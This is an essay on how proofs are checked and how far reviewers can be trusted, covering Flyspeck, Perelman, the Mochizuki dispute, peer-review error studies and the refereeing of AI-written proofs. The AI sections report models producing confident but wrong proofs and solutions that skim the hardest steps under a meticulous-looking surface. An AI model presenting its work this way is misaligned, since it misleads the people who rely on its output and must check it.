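The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser on average than the one supermarkets use to stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof with about 250 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, gave it to a panel led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, a Hungarian specialist in packing problems.

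The panel had twelve referees, where most papers get one, and its leader was an authority on this kind of problem. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the referees said after four years that they were "99% certain" that the proof was correct. MacPherson told Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy.

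MacPherson also explained the basis for the 99% figure. The referees had run a long seminar and tested many individual claims in the proof, some of which took weeks to confirm, and every claim they tested was correct. This is better evidence that Hales is careful than that the whole proof is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 1,000 steps and the referees check 100 of them at random. If one step in twenty is wrong, the chance that they find no error is less than 1%, so a clean result shows that the author is careful. If only one step in the whole proof is wrong, they have a 90% chance of missing it. Real referees look hardest at the steps they distrust instead of choosing at random, but their confidence in the parts they hadn't checked must still have rested largely on Hales's record in the parts they had.

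The calculations were also hard to check. The referees could use their knowledge of geometry to judge whether the programs were computing the right things, but no one could confirm gigabytes of results by reading them. In 2005 the *Annals* published a shortened version of the text without the certification MacPherson had hoped for.

In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He and 21 collaborators finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one family of inequalities took about 5,000 processor hours. Many collaborators were experts in formal proof who had never worked on packing. This would have counted against them on an ordinary panel of referees, but it mattered little here because the software would have rejected an invalid step no matter who wrote it.

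### Perelman's proof: checking by rewriting

Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three papers online, 68 pages in all, but did not submit them to a journal, so no editor chose referees for them. They outlined a proof of Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which classifies three-dimensional spaces and includes the Poincaré conjecture as a special case. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow, a method that gradually smooths out the shape of a space. He left out a great deal that even specialists could not fill in quickly.

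Mathematicians had good reasons to make the effort. Perelman had already solved a well-known problem in geometry, and the papers dealt with obstacles that experts in Ricci flow knew had stalled Hamilton's programme. In April 2003 he lectured on the work in the United States and answered questions about it.

Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote out the details of Perelman's proof. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes in 2003 and completed them in May 2006. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an article of more than 300 pages the following month, and John Morgan and Gang Tian released a book-length account in July. Kleiner and Lott reported that Perelman's papers contained some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but that his own methods could repair them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules required general acceptance of a proof before it could award its million-dollar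 prize for the Poincaré conjecture. It awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, and he declined it.

All six were established geometers or topologists, but nobody had certified them as competent beforehand. They earned trust as checkers by producing work that others could check. A referee who misunderstands a step can write "correct" beside it, but someone who has to expand the step into five pages will probably get stuck or write out the mistake where a colleague can find it. This makes a written reconstruction much stronger evidence than a favourable report based on equally long study.

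The three accounts were not fully independent. All three teams started from Perelman's text, and Kleiner and Lott's notes were public while the others were writing. Cao and Zhu later acknowledged in an erratum that they had reproduced part of those notes.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture: who has understood?

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c that have no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30, much smaller than c. Such cases are rare. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, explains, the conjecture claims that for every ε > 0, only finitely many of these triples satisfy

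```
c > d^(1 + ε)
```

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 600 pages that he said contained a proof. He had worked alone for much of two decades on the theory behind it, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), his reputation led many mathematicians to assume that the proof was sound and that they only had to catch up with him. They still could not follow it after workshops in 2015 and 2016, which Mochizuki refused to attend. Within months of the posting, O'Neil had objected that a claim doesn't count as proved until its author has convinced other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. Perelman's papers were also very hard to read, but he had travelled to explain them.

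In 2018, Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in the branch of geometry on which IUT draws, went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They came away convinced that it had a serious, irreparable gap at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki's theory uses many separately labelled copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that one can treat the copies as identical without losing anything, and that the inequality Mochizuki needs then does not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had equated different objects. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* reports that he still rejects their argument and maintains that they do not understand his work.

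This reply is hard for an outsider to assess. Normally, a specialist who identifies the step where a proof fails shows some competence by doing so. Mochizuki treats the objection itself as evidence of incompetence, and if he is right, no critic who makes it can qualify as a checker. But if understanding IUT requires accepting Corollary 3.12, every qualified checker will agree with him, and their agreement is no evidence that the proof is correct. The critics could make the same mistake by assuming that anyone who accepts the step has not thought about it properly.

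Publication did not resolve the dispute. Mochizuki's work appeared in 2021 in the *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, his own institute's journal, where he was editor-in-chief. The other editors said in 2020 that he had taken no part in the decision. That answers the charge that he approved his own paper, but his colleagues still chose the referees, and readers do not know who the referees were or how they dealt with Corollary 3.12. The review took exceptionally long. Asahi Shimbun's *間違い見つけたら1.4億円 「未来からやって来た数学理論」の正体* reports that eight and a half years passed between release and publication. It also reports that a prize of one million dollars was offered in 2023 for proving the theory wrong. The prize may encourage more people to look for errors, but someone competent still has to decide whether a claimed error is real.

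Counting supporters and doubters doesn't help much either. A small group around Mochizuki supports the proof and few people outside it do, but most of the doubters have not read all 600 pages, and many rely on Scholze and Stix. On Coady's view, their deference is still some evidence, because number theorists have had many chances to test Scholze's judgement on other problems. It is weaker evidence than the same number of separate readings would be.

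People who try to mediate also run into trouble. Mochizuki denounced James Douglas Boyd's 2025 report on the dispute. A commenter on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a post on Woit's blog, which has long been sceptical of the proof, found the report garbled and complained that it made the disagreement look like one about the philosophy of mathematics.

Mochizuki and several collaborators have started one of the two efforts now under way to formalise IUT in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a progress report from April, presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. At that point his group had only skeletal code for the disputed step, and it was not ready for public release.

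The other effort is Project LANA, a collaboration between ZEN University, Utrecht University and the University of Alberta (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT*, 2026). Its members began preparing in 2023 and announced the project on 31 March 2026. In an interim report on 17 July, they said that for many of them, at least, it remained unclear how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result before it. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) gives two difficulties. Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of a certain size are "tautologically equivalent". They also do not explain how one of several possible outputs of a procedure is identified with data fixed by its input.

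The project is suspending judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture. Its members do not rule out a real gap, but say they may instead not understand the proof deeply enough. This admission deserves some weight because the project's leader, Fumiharu Kato, has written a popular book about IUT and had no obvious wish to find it obscure, and because his group has spent far longer on the papers than an ordinary referee could. But its members knew where Scholze and Stix had objected, so they did not discover the difficulty at that step independently. In August 2026, Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported that most of the field still regarded the conjecture as open and that hardly any expert would comment.

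A successful, complete formalisation would settle the abc conjecture. The conjecture is short and uses only elementary ideas, so number theorists on both sides could agree on the formal statement, and if the kernel accepted a proof, nobody would have to decide who understands IUT. A failed attempt would be less conclusive. Unless Mochizuki had written the code himself, he could say that the people who wrote it had misunderstood the theory, as he has said of Scholze and Stix.

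## How often competent reviewers find errors

An editor can't tell from a referee's reputation how many mistakes that person overlooks. To measure this, researchers have to give reviewers work with known flaws, or give many reviewers the same work and compare their verdicts. A few have done so, using proofs of a page or less in mathematics and full-length papers in medicine.

### Short proofs with clear mistakes

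In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University whether six short proofs were valid. The participants read each proof alone on a screen and took as long as they liked. Four of the proofs concerned the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
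|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiples of 3, with false algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Multiples of 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Multiples of 3, with the main step unexplained | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Multiples of 3, assuming the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, using a false claim | 0 | 8 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. In Proof 6, the author claims that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The students accepted these three proofs 28 times out of 54, which is no better than chance.

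Thirty-six correct rejections out of 36 is a good result, but the test was small. Checkers with a miss rate of 8% would get the same result about one time in twenty. The conditions were also favourable, because the mathematicians knew that some of the proofs might be invalid, and Inglis and Alcock had told them that students wrote the first four. By contrast, a referee who receives eighty pages from a Fields medallist expects them to be right and can't see the whole argument at once.

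Cameras in the screen recorded where the participants looked. The mathematicians didn't take significantly longer than the students, but they moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In Proof 6, the mathematicians looked back to the previous line and returned mostly where one line was supposed to follow from another, and much less where the author was only introducing notation. The students showed the same pattern more weakly, and spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. Inglis and Alcock inferred that the mathematicians worked harder to find the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next.

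Mathematicians often say they skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. In this experiment, half of their reading time had passed, on average, before they first looked at the last line. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements didn't fit that description. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. An editor who asks a checker how she read a proof may therefore get a sincere but inaccurate answer. It is safer to ask for her notes, because they would show the lemmas she tested and the examples she tested them on.

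### Proofs on which mathematicians disagree

The mathematicians were almost evenly divided over Proofs 2, 3 and 5. Annie Selden and John Selden, who had used the first four proofs in an earlier study of students, called Proof 2 "The Real Thing", yet 5 of the 12 mathematicians rejected it. One of them thought the author had most of what the proof needed but had put it in the wrong order and explained it badly. If Proof 2 is sound, only 58% of these mathematicians accepted a sound proof, far below the 95% acceptance rate assumed for the ordinary checker in the earlier probability example. A rejection is much weaker evidence of a mistake when checkers reject so many sound proofs.

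Proof 5 is about a formula from first-year calculus, that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating a power of x works for every power except −1. The author of Proof 5 chooses the constant in that rule so that the integral of xᵏ becomes

```
(x^(k+1) − 1) / (k + 1)
```

and then lets k approach −1, where this expression approaches ln x. The formula is correct, but the argument has gaps. The author assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, and treats a quantity that changes with k as if it were fixed. A competent reader can fill both gaps with standard results. One mathematician objected that the author never says how e and the logarithm are defined, so it is unclear what the proof may assume. Another thought it was "probably valid", but with many hidden assumptions.

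Inglis and Alcock then tried a similar proof on a larger sample with Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber. According to Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, 29 of the 109 mathematicians who completed this survey judged the proof valid and 80 invalid. Inglis and his colleagues reported their results in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013). Applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted the proof a reason others had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

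If the 29 had overlooked something, more of them should have changed their minds when they saw the objection. Inglis and his colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not all share a single standard of validity. Hanna and Larvor are more cautious, because nobody knows how carefully the participants read, and people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. The 29 may also have meant only that they could turn the text into a valid argument themselves.

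No one can calculate a miss rate from the survey without knowing whether the proof is valid. Among the mathematicians, 27% accepted the proof and 73% rejected it, so at least 27% were wrong, unless they were answering different questions. Someone who relies on a checker needs to know which question the checker answered, because calling a proof correct might mean that the text as written establishes the theorem or that the checker could fill the gaps.

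Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. They knew that colleagues might judge these unusual arguments differently.

Mathematicians can disagree widely about how careful a proof is. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed 112 mathematicians a short published proof and asked how well words such as "rigorous", "meticulous" and "careful" described it. The ratings varied widely, although the proof came from a well-known collection of especially elegant ones. A referee's remark that a paper is carefully written may therefore reflect the referee's taste as much as the paper.

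### Planted errors in medical papers

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted ten major and thirteen minor errors in it. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 reviewed it. The table covers the 199 reviewers whose recommendations Baxt and his colleagues reported.

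| Recommendation | Reviewers | Average share of major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% |

Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers didn't notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. This flaw in a medical paper is like a proof that doesn't establish the theorem in its title, and a checker should notice it even without redoing any calculation.

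In the same year, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published a similar experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition affected how many weaknesses they found.

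Sara Schroter and colleagues then ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers, published in 2008. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that they removed the authors' names from three papers about medical trials and added nine major errors to each. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical account of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often found a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was noticed by more than 60% of those who recommended rejection and fewer than 40% of the others.

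In the three experiments, reviewers missed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the serious errors. They may do no better with errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

Reviewers who overlook errors may still reject a flawed paper. Only 15 of Baxt's 199 reviewers, about 8%, recommended accepting the fictitious paper. A reviewer who finds two of its ten major errors has enough reason to reject it, and may not bother to list any others. But this also makes a paper with many errors an easy test. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. She then has a 96% chance of noticing at least one of nine errors, but only a 30% chance of noticing an error that is alone in the paper. A serious research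 proof is likely to contain at most one fatal gap, so its referee could not miss most of the errors and still have grounds to reject it, as reviewers in these trials could.

The 30% detection rate for medical reviewers is not a reliable estimate for mathematicians. Medical reviewers spend much of their effort on a paper's importance and presentation, and Schroter's reviewers took about two hours per paper. A mathematical referee may spend weeks on one proof and can stop at every step that doesn't follow. Still, the trials show that experienced reviewers can write a confident, detailed report while missing most of the errors.

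### Whether training helps

Schroter's team also randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and found that training made only a slight difference to the number of errors they detected. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect of training on the quality of their reports. The trials covered workshops, study packages, mentoring and feedback from editors. Many reviewers dropped out, and the results varied so much that the combined figure doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

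These courses were short, and a two-hour lesson on reviewing could hardly replace years of experience with statistics. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, a 2023 commentary, suggests that longer, more structured programmes might work better, and suggests giving reviewers test manuscripts to measure how accurately they find problems. Even if training doesn't improve reviewers, editors might use such tests to choose among them.

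At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues used an AI system to comment on about 20,000 randomly chosen reviews before authors saw them. The system pointed out vague criticisms and apparent misunderstandings of the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Thakkar's team measured changes in what reviewers wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers found more errors in the papers.

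### Credentials and review quality

Editors seldom have test results, so they look at a reviewer's training and position. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied whether this works at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate every review from 1 to 5. They compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with the ratings of 2,856 reviews those reviewers wrote over four years.

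Callaham and Tercier found that academic rank, formal training in appraising research and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Working at a university-run hospital did, as did experience judging grant applications or sitting on an editorial board, depending on how they measured quality. But all the information together barely helped predict review quality. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, their statistical model would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time.

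Earlier studies were slightly more useful to editors choosing reviewers. Callaham and Tercier describe one which found that reviewers had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, were known to the editor and didn't know who the authors were. Reviewers with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. But only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and only three editors did the rating. In a study at another journal, the reviewers with the highest rank and reputation wrote proportionally fewer good reviews than others and declined more invitations. Several studies also found that younger reviewers did better. Callaham and Tercier suggest that they may have more time and motivation.

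Credentials may still be useful evidence, because nearly everyone in the sample was a trained doctor whom an editor had already judged suitable. The *Annals* also stops using reviewers who regularly write poor reviews, and its editors had rated fewer than 7% of the reviews in the study unsatisfactory. Among such people, a professorship may add little information, just as height may not predict who scores most on a professional basketball team. But a degree in geometry could be very good evidence that someone can check a geometric proof better than a member of the public can. The ratings were also editors' opinions of the reviews, so an editor who had missed a flaw in a paper might give a 5 to a persuasive review that missed it too.

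### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, who may know the subject unusually well but may also be the author's friends. In *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (2006), Elizabeth Wager, Emma Parkin and Pritpal Tamber compared reviews of 100 medical manuscripts, each reviewed by one person the author had suggested and one the editor had found. People who didn't know which was which rated the reviews, and the average quality was nearly the same.

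The recommendations differed more. In the first round, 47 of the author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 10 recommended rejection, compared with 35 and 23 of the reviewers chosen by editors. The gap mostly disappeared after the authors revised their papers. In a 2006 study of 329 manuscripts at ten biomedical journals, Schroter and colleagues also found that author-suggested reviewers wrote equally good reviews but were more favourable.

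The suggested reviewers might be too lenient, or they might recognise the value of work that other reviewers underrate. These studies can't show which is true, because nobody knew which papers were sound. An editor could still learn something from a suggested reviewer who recommends rejection, since that person had less reason to do so.

### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, did this with 166 papers. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted slightly under a quarter of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

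Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after the conference had grown several times larger. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. So the decisions had already been quite arbitrary, and the conference's growth had not made them noticeably more so.

The two committees in 2014 could disagree about a paper without either being mistaken, because they were also choosing the most interesting papers for a limited number of places. If correctness had been the only question, at least one committee would have been wrong about each of the 43 papers they disagreed on, which is an error rate of at least 13% averaged over both committees. High agreement would not have shown that the reviewers were accurate, because two committees can miss the same mistake. Experiments like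 these measure how much a decision depends on who makes it. An editor could run one on the correctness of long proofs by asking two referees to work separately, but finding even one referee is hard.

### How software matches reviewers to papers

A conference with thousands of submissions can't rely on an editor's knowledge of who works on what, so its organisers use software to compare the text of each submission with papers that each potential reviewer has written. The software expresses the result as a number called a *similarity score*.

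One simple method counts how often each word occurs in a text, then gives less weight to words that are common everywhere, such as "theorem". Suppose that only three words matter. In a submission on Ricci flow, "Ricci" gets a weight of 3, "entropy" 2 and "knot" 0. In one geometer's papers the weights are 2, 2 and 1. To compute the score, the software multiplies the matching weights, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that long texts gain no advantage:

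```
            3×2 + 2×2 + 0×1
------------------------------------- = 0.92
√(3² + 2² + 0²) × √(2² + 2² + 1²)
```

A knot theorist with weights of 0, 1 and 3 scores only 0.18. Newer programs use a neural network to produce the lists of numbers, so they can match related topics even when two authors use different words. Another program then assigns reviewers to maximise total similarity, while ensuring that every paper gets enough reviewers and no reviewer gets too many papers.

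Ivan Stelmakh, John Wieting, Graham Neubig and Nihar Shah (2023) tested several of these methods in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*. They collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who named papers they had recently read and rated how well qualified they were to review each one. They then used each method to predict which of two papers a researcher was better qualified to review. The predictions were wrong in 12% to 30% of the easy cases, where the researcher's ratings were far apart, and in 36% to 43% of the hard cases. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

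The researchers' ratings are a better guide than a word count because the researchers had read the papers. But people can misjudge their own competence, and none of the 58 had to find a planted error. The scores also describe a whole submission, while a proof may fail at a single step that uses methods from another field. In the earlier example of a flawed proof about fluid flow, a program might find a reviewer who had written extensively about fluids but had never worked with the kind of estimate the proof depended on.

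## Experts reading AI-written proofs

A referee reading an AI-written proof can't assume what they would about a human specialist's paper: that somebody has thought the argument through, that other mathematicians know the author's earlier work, and that the author will probably answer emailed questions about it.

Most of the evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems that they have solved but not published. Scientific American reports that when the organisers first tried their ten problems on public models, the models produced a confident proof of each, but only two of the proofs were correct. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as saying that it takes "quite a lot of effort" to convince oneself that such a proof is right, and that AI systems somehow don't write "in an honest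 way".

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's referees found AI solutions tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and rush past the hardest ones, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments". Human authors usually give the most space to the difficult part, so a referee can tell from the layout where to slow down. The layout of these AI solutions was a misleading guide to where the difficulty lay.

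A referee's approval is also weaker evidence when the author has no reputation. In an earlier example, a referee accepted every sound proof and 40% of flawed ones, and that referee's approval raised the chance that a trusted author's proof was right from 90% to 96%. In First Proof's second test, 17 of 39 solutions passed. If the same referee accepted one of those 39 solutions, the chance that it was right would be only about 66%. A model can build a record, but the record goes out of date when the company replaces the model, possibly within months.

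Questions about an AI-written proof are also harder to settle. Nicholas Katz could email Wiles about a step he didn't follow. Users can question a model, but the reply is new text that someone has to check, and it may not explain what the original sentence meant. In First Proof's second test, the referees could not ask questions. One solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to guess the meaning. They found an interpretation that made the proof correct and passed it.

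### Two gradings of the same olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that three former medallists had graded the proofs independently and reached "unanimous consensus". Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, but the olympiad's coordinators had graded its proofs by the criteria they used for students.

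Thang Luong of Google DeepMind was among those who objected that OpenAI's graders had not used the official guidelines, so nobody could verify the medal. He worked for a competitor, but the objection has some merit. The guidelines determine how many of a problem's seven points to deduct for a small omission, and OpenAI's reported score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold, so one point fewer would have earned silver.

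The guidelines matter less for judging whether the five proofs are correct. Former medallists are probably competent to do that, and OpenAI published the proofs, which are short enough for many people to read. OpenAI chose the graders, which is a better reason to doubt their independence than their competence. The choice of graders matters more for research proofs, because few outsiders can repeat the grading.

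### The answer OpenAI changed its mind about

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems whose human solutions were five pages or less. The organisers gave anyone who wanted to try them about a week. They had no money and no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the answers. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet". Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, later told Johnson that AI systems had solved around six to eight of the ten.

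OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "based on feedback from experts" at least six, including problem 2, had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI had reduced the number to five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had led it to believe that its answer to problem 2 was incorrect.

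The company corrected itself quickly and in public. But it did not name its experts, so an outsider can't tell whether a specialist read the answer to problem 2 and missed the flaw, or nobody suitable read it. OpenAI researcher James Lee wrote that he and his colleagues were particularly pleased with the answers to problems 4 and 6, which came from fields familiar to many of them, but he did not say this of problem 2.

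After experts commented on some of the proofs, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify certain passages, and for some problems a person chose the best of several attempts. The revisions make the proofs easier to check, but an expert who has helped to improve a proof is a less independent judge of it. OpenAI said the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

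For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times to work on one problem. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. A technical fault stopped one system from answering one problem, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

The organisers asked the mathematician who had contributed each problem to suggest qualified referees. Journal editors find referees in a similar way, but a problem's contributor has no reason to want a particular AI system to do well. After several rounds of invitations, three people per problem agreed. The 30 referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them reviewed each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide which system had produced it. The referees received modest research funding. Anthropic and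 OpenAI had donated to the project without conditions, and none of their money went to the editors.

The referees chose among four verdicts, and some weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error that they wouldn't need to see the correction. They also told the referees to give any correct, comprehensible proof at least a verdict of minor revisions, however badly written it was.

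| Final verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. For a problem about random fluctuations in heat flow, all three referees rated a solution essentially flawless, though its argument differed from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. So these referees did not reject the proof merely because its approach was unfamiliar.

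Even correct solutions took a lot of work to check. One referee, who found nothing wrong with a proof about lattices, warned that its technical arguments were so interwoven and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The referees also had the advantage of being able to compare the AI solutions with existing proofs. The people who set the problems already had these proofs, which were at most eight pages long and had been checked by another expert. Two AI solutions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, which is easy to spot if you know the answer. A referee reading a proof of an open problem has no known proof to compare it with, so the same 30 people would probably have missed more errors in proofs of open problems.

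For the third batch, in October, 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers could now receive negative scores, while a blank answer received zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, points out that this scoring makes the work of reading an incorrect proof part of the test. Nine of the survey's authors had worked on one of the systems in the second batch, a conflict of interest they disclose.

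The results improved. First Proof (2026) reported that the best harness, ProofCouncil, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra answered seven. The writing was still weaker than the mathematics. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores, and reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The survey warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

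### How far the graders agreed

Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' recommendations for the second batch but did not calculate an agreement rate. Their summaries describe several disagreements, all fairly small. One referee thought a proof in computability theory was essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions. For a proof about matroids (abstract models of dependence), the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The summaries mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed.

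The First Proof referees agreed with each other much more than the participants in the survey of the calculus proof did. They had clearer instructions, since they knew that poor exposition was no reason to fail a correct proof, and they were specialists in the subject of each problem. But their verdicts were not fully independent, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. They worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only to clarify, and those who relied on the same human solution had the same idea of what a correct answer should contain.

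Researchers have begun to use the referees' reports to test software that looks for errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of the proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with the errors that referees had reported as the answer key. If a program found a real error that all the referees had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm. Such a comparison also cannot show whether a referee who uses the program catches more errors than one who works alone. Testing that would require giving the same proofs to experts with and without the software.

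Some readers now ask AI systems for a second opinion. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's October results. ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. A reader can't tell how much this counts against the result without knowing how often ChatGPT rejects correct proofs.

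### Invited comments on the unit-distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and offered $300, later $500, for a proof or disproof. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Outside mathematicians commented on the result at the company's invitation. Johnson quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called it a "spectacular solution", and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who wrote that AI was helping people explore "the cathedral of mathematics" more fully.

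Alon is a leading authority on combinatorics, and Bloom runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, so both are good people to ask. Bloom had also shown he was willing to contradict OpenAI. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom immediately called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This episode gives a reason non-experts can understand for trusting Bloom's praise seven months later.

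The episode also shows a limit to what Bloom could vouch for. He knew at once what the label on his site meant, but he had not known that the ten problems were solved. The praise that Johnson quotes is about the importance of the unit-distance result. Like a "quick opinion" for a journal, it doesn't show which parts of the proof the commentator checked.

### Ten results in August

OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, released in August 2026, covered subjects from geometry and group theory to quantum information, too wide a range for any single referee. OpenAI says an internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean.

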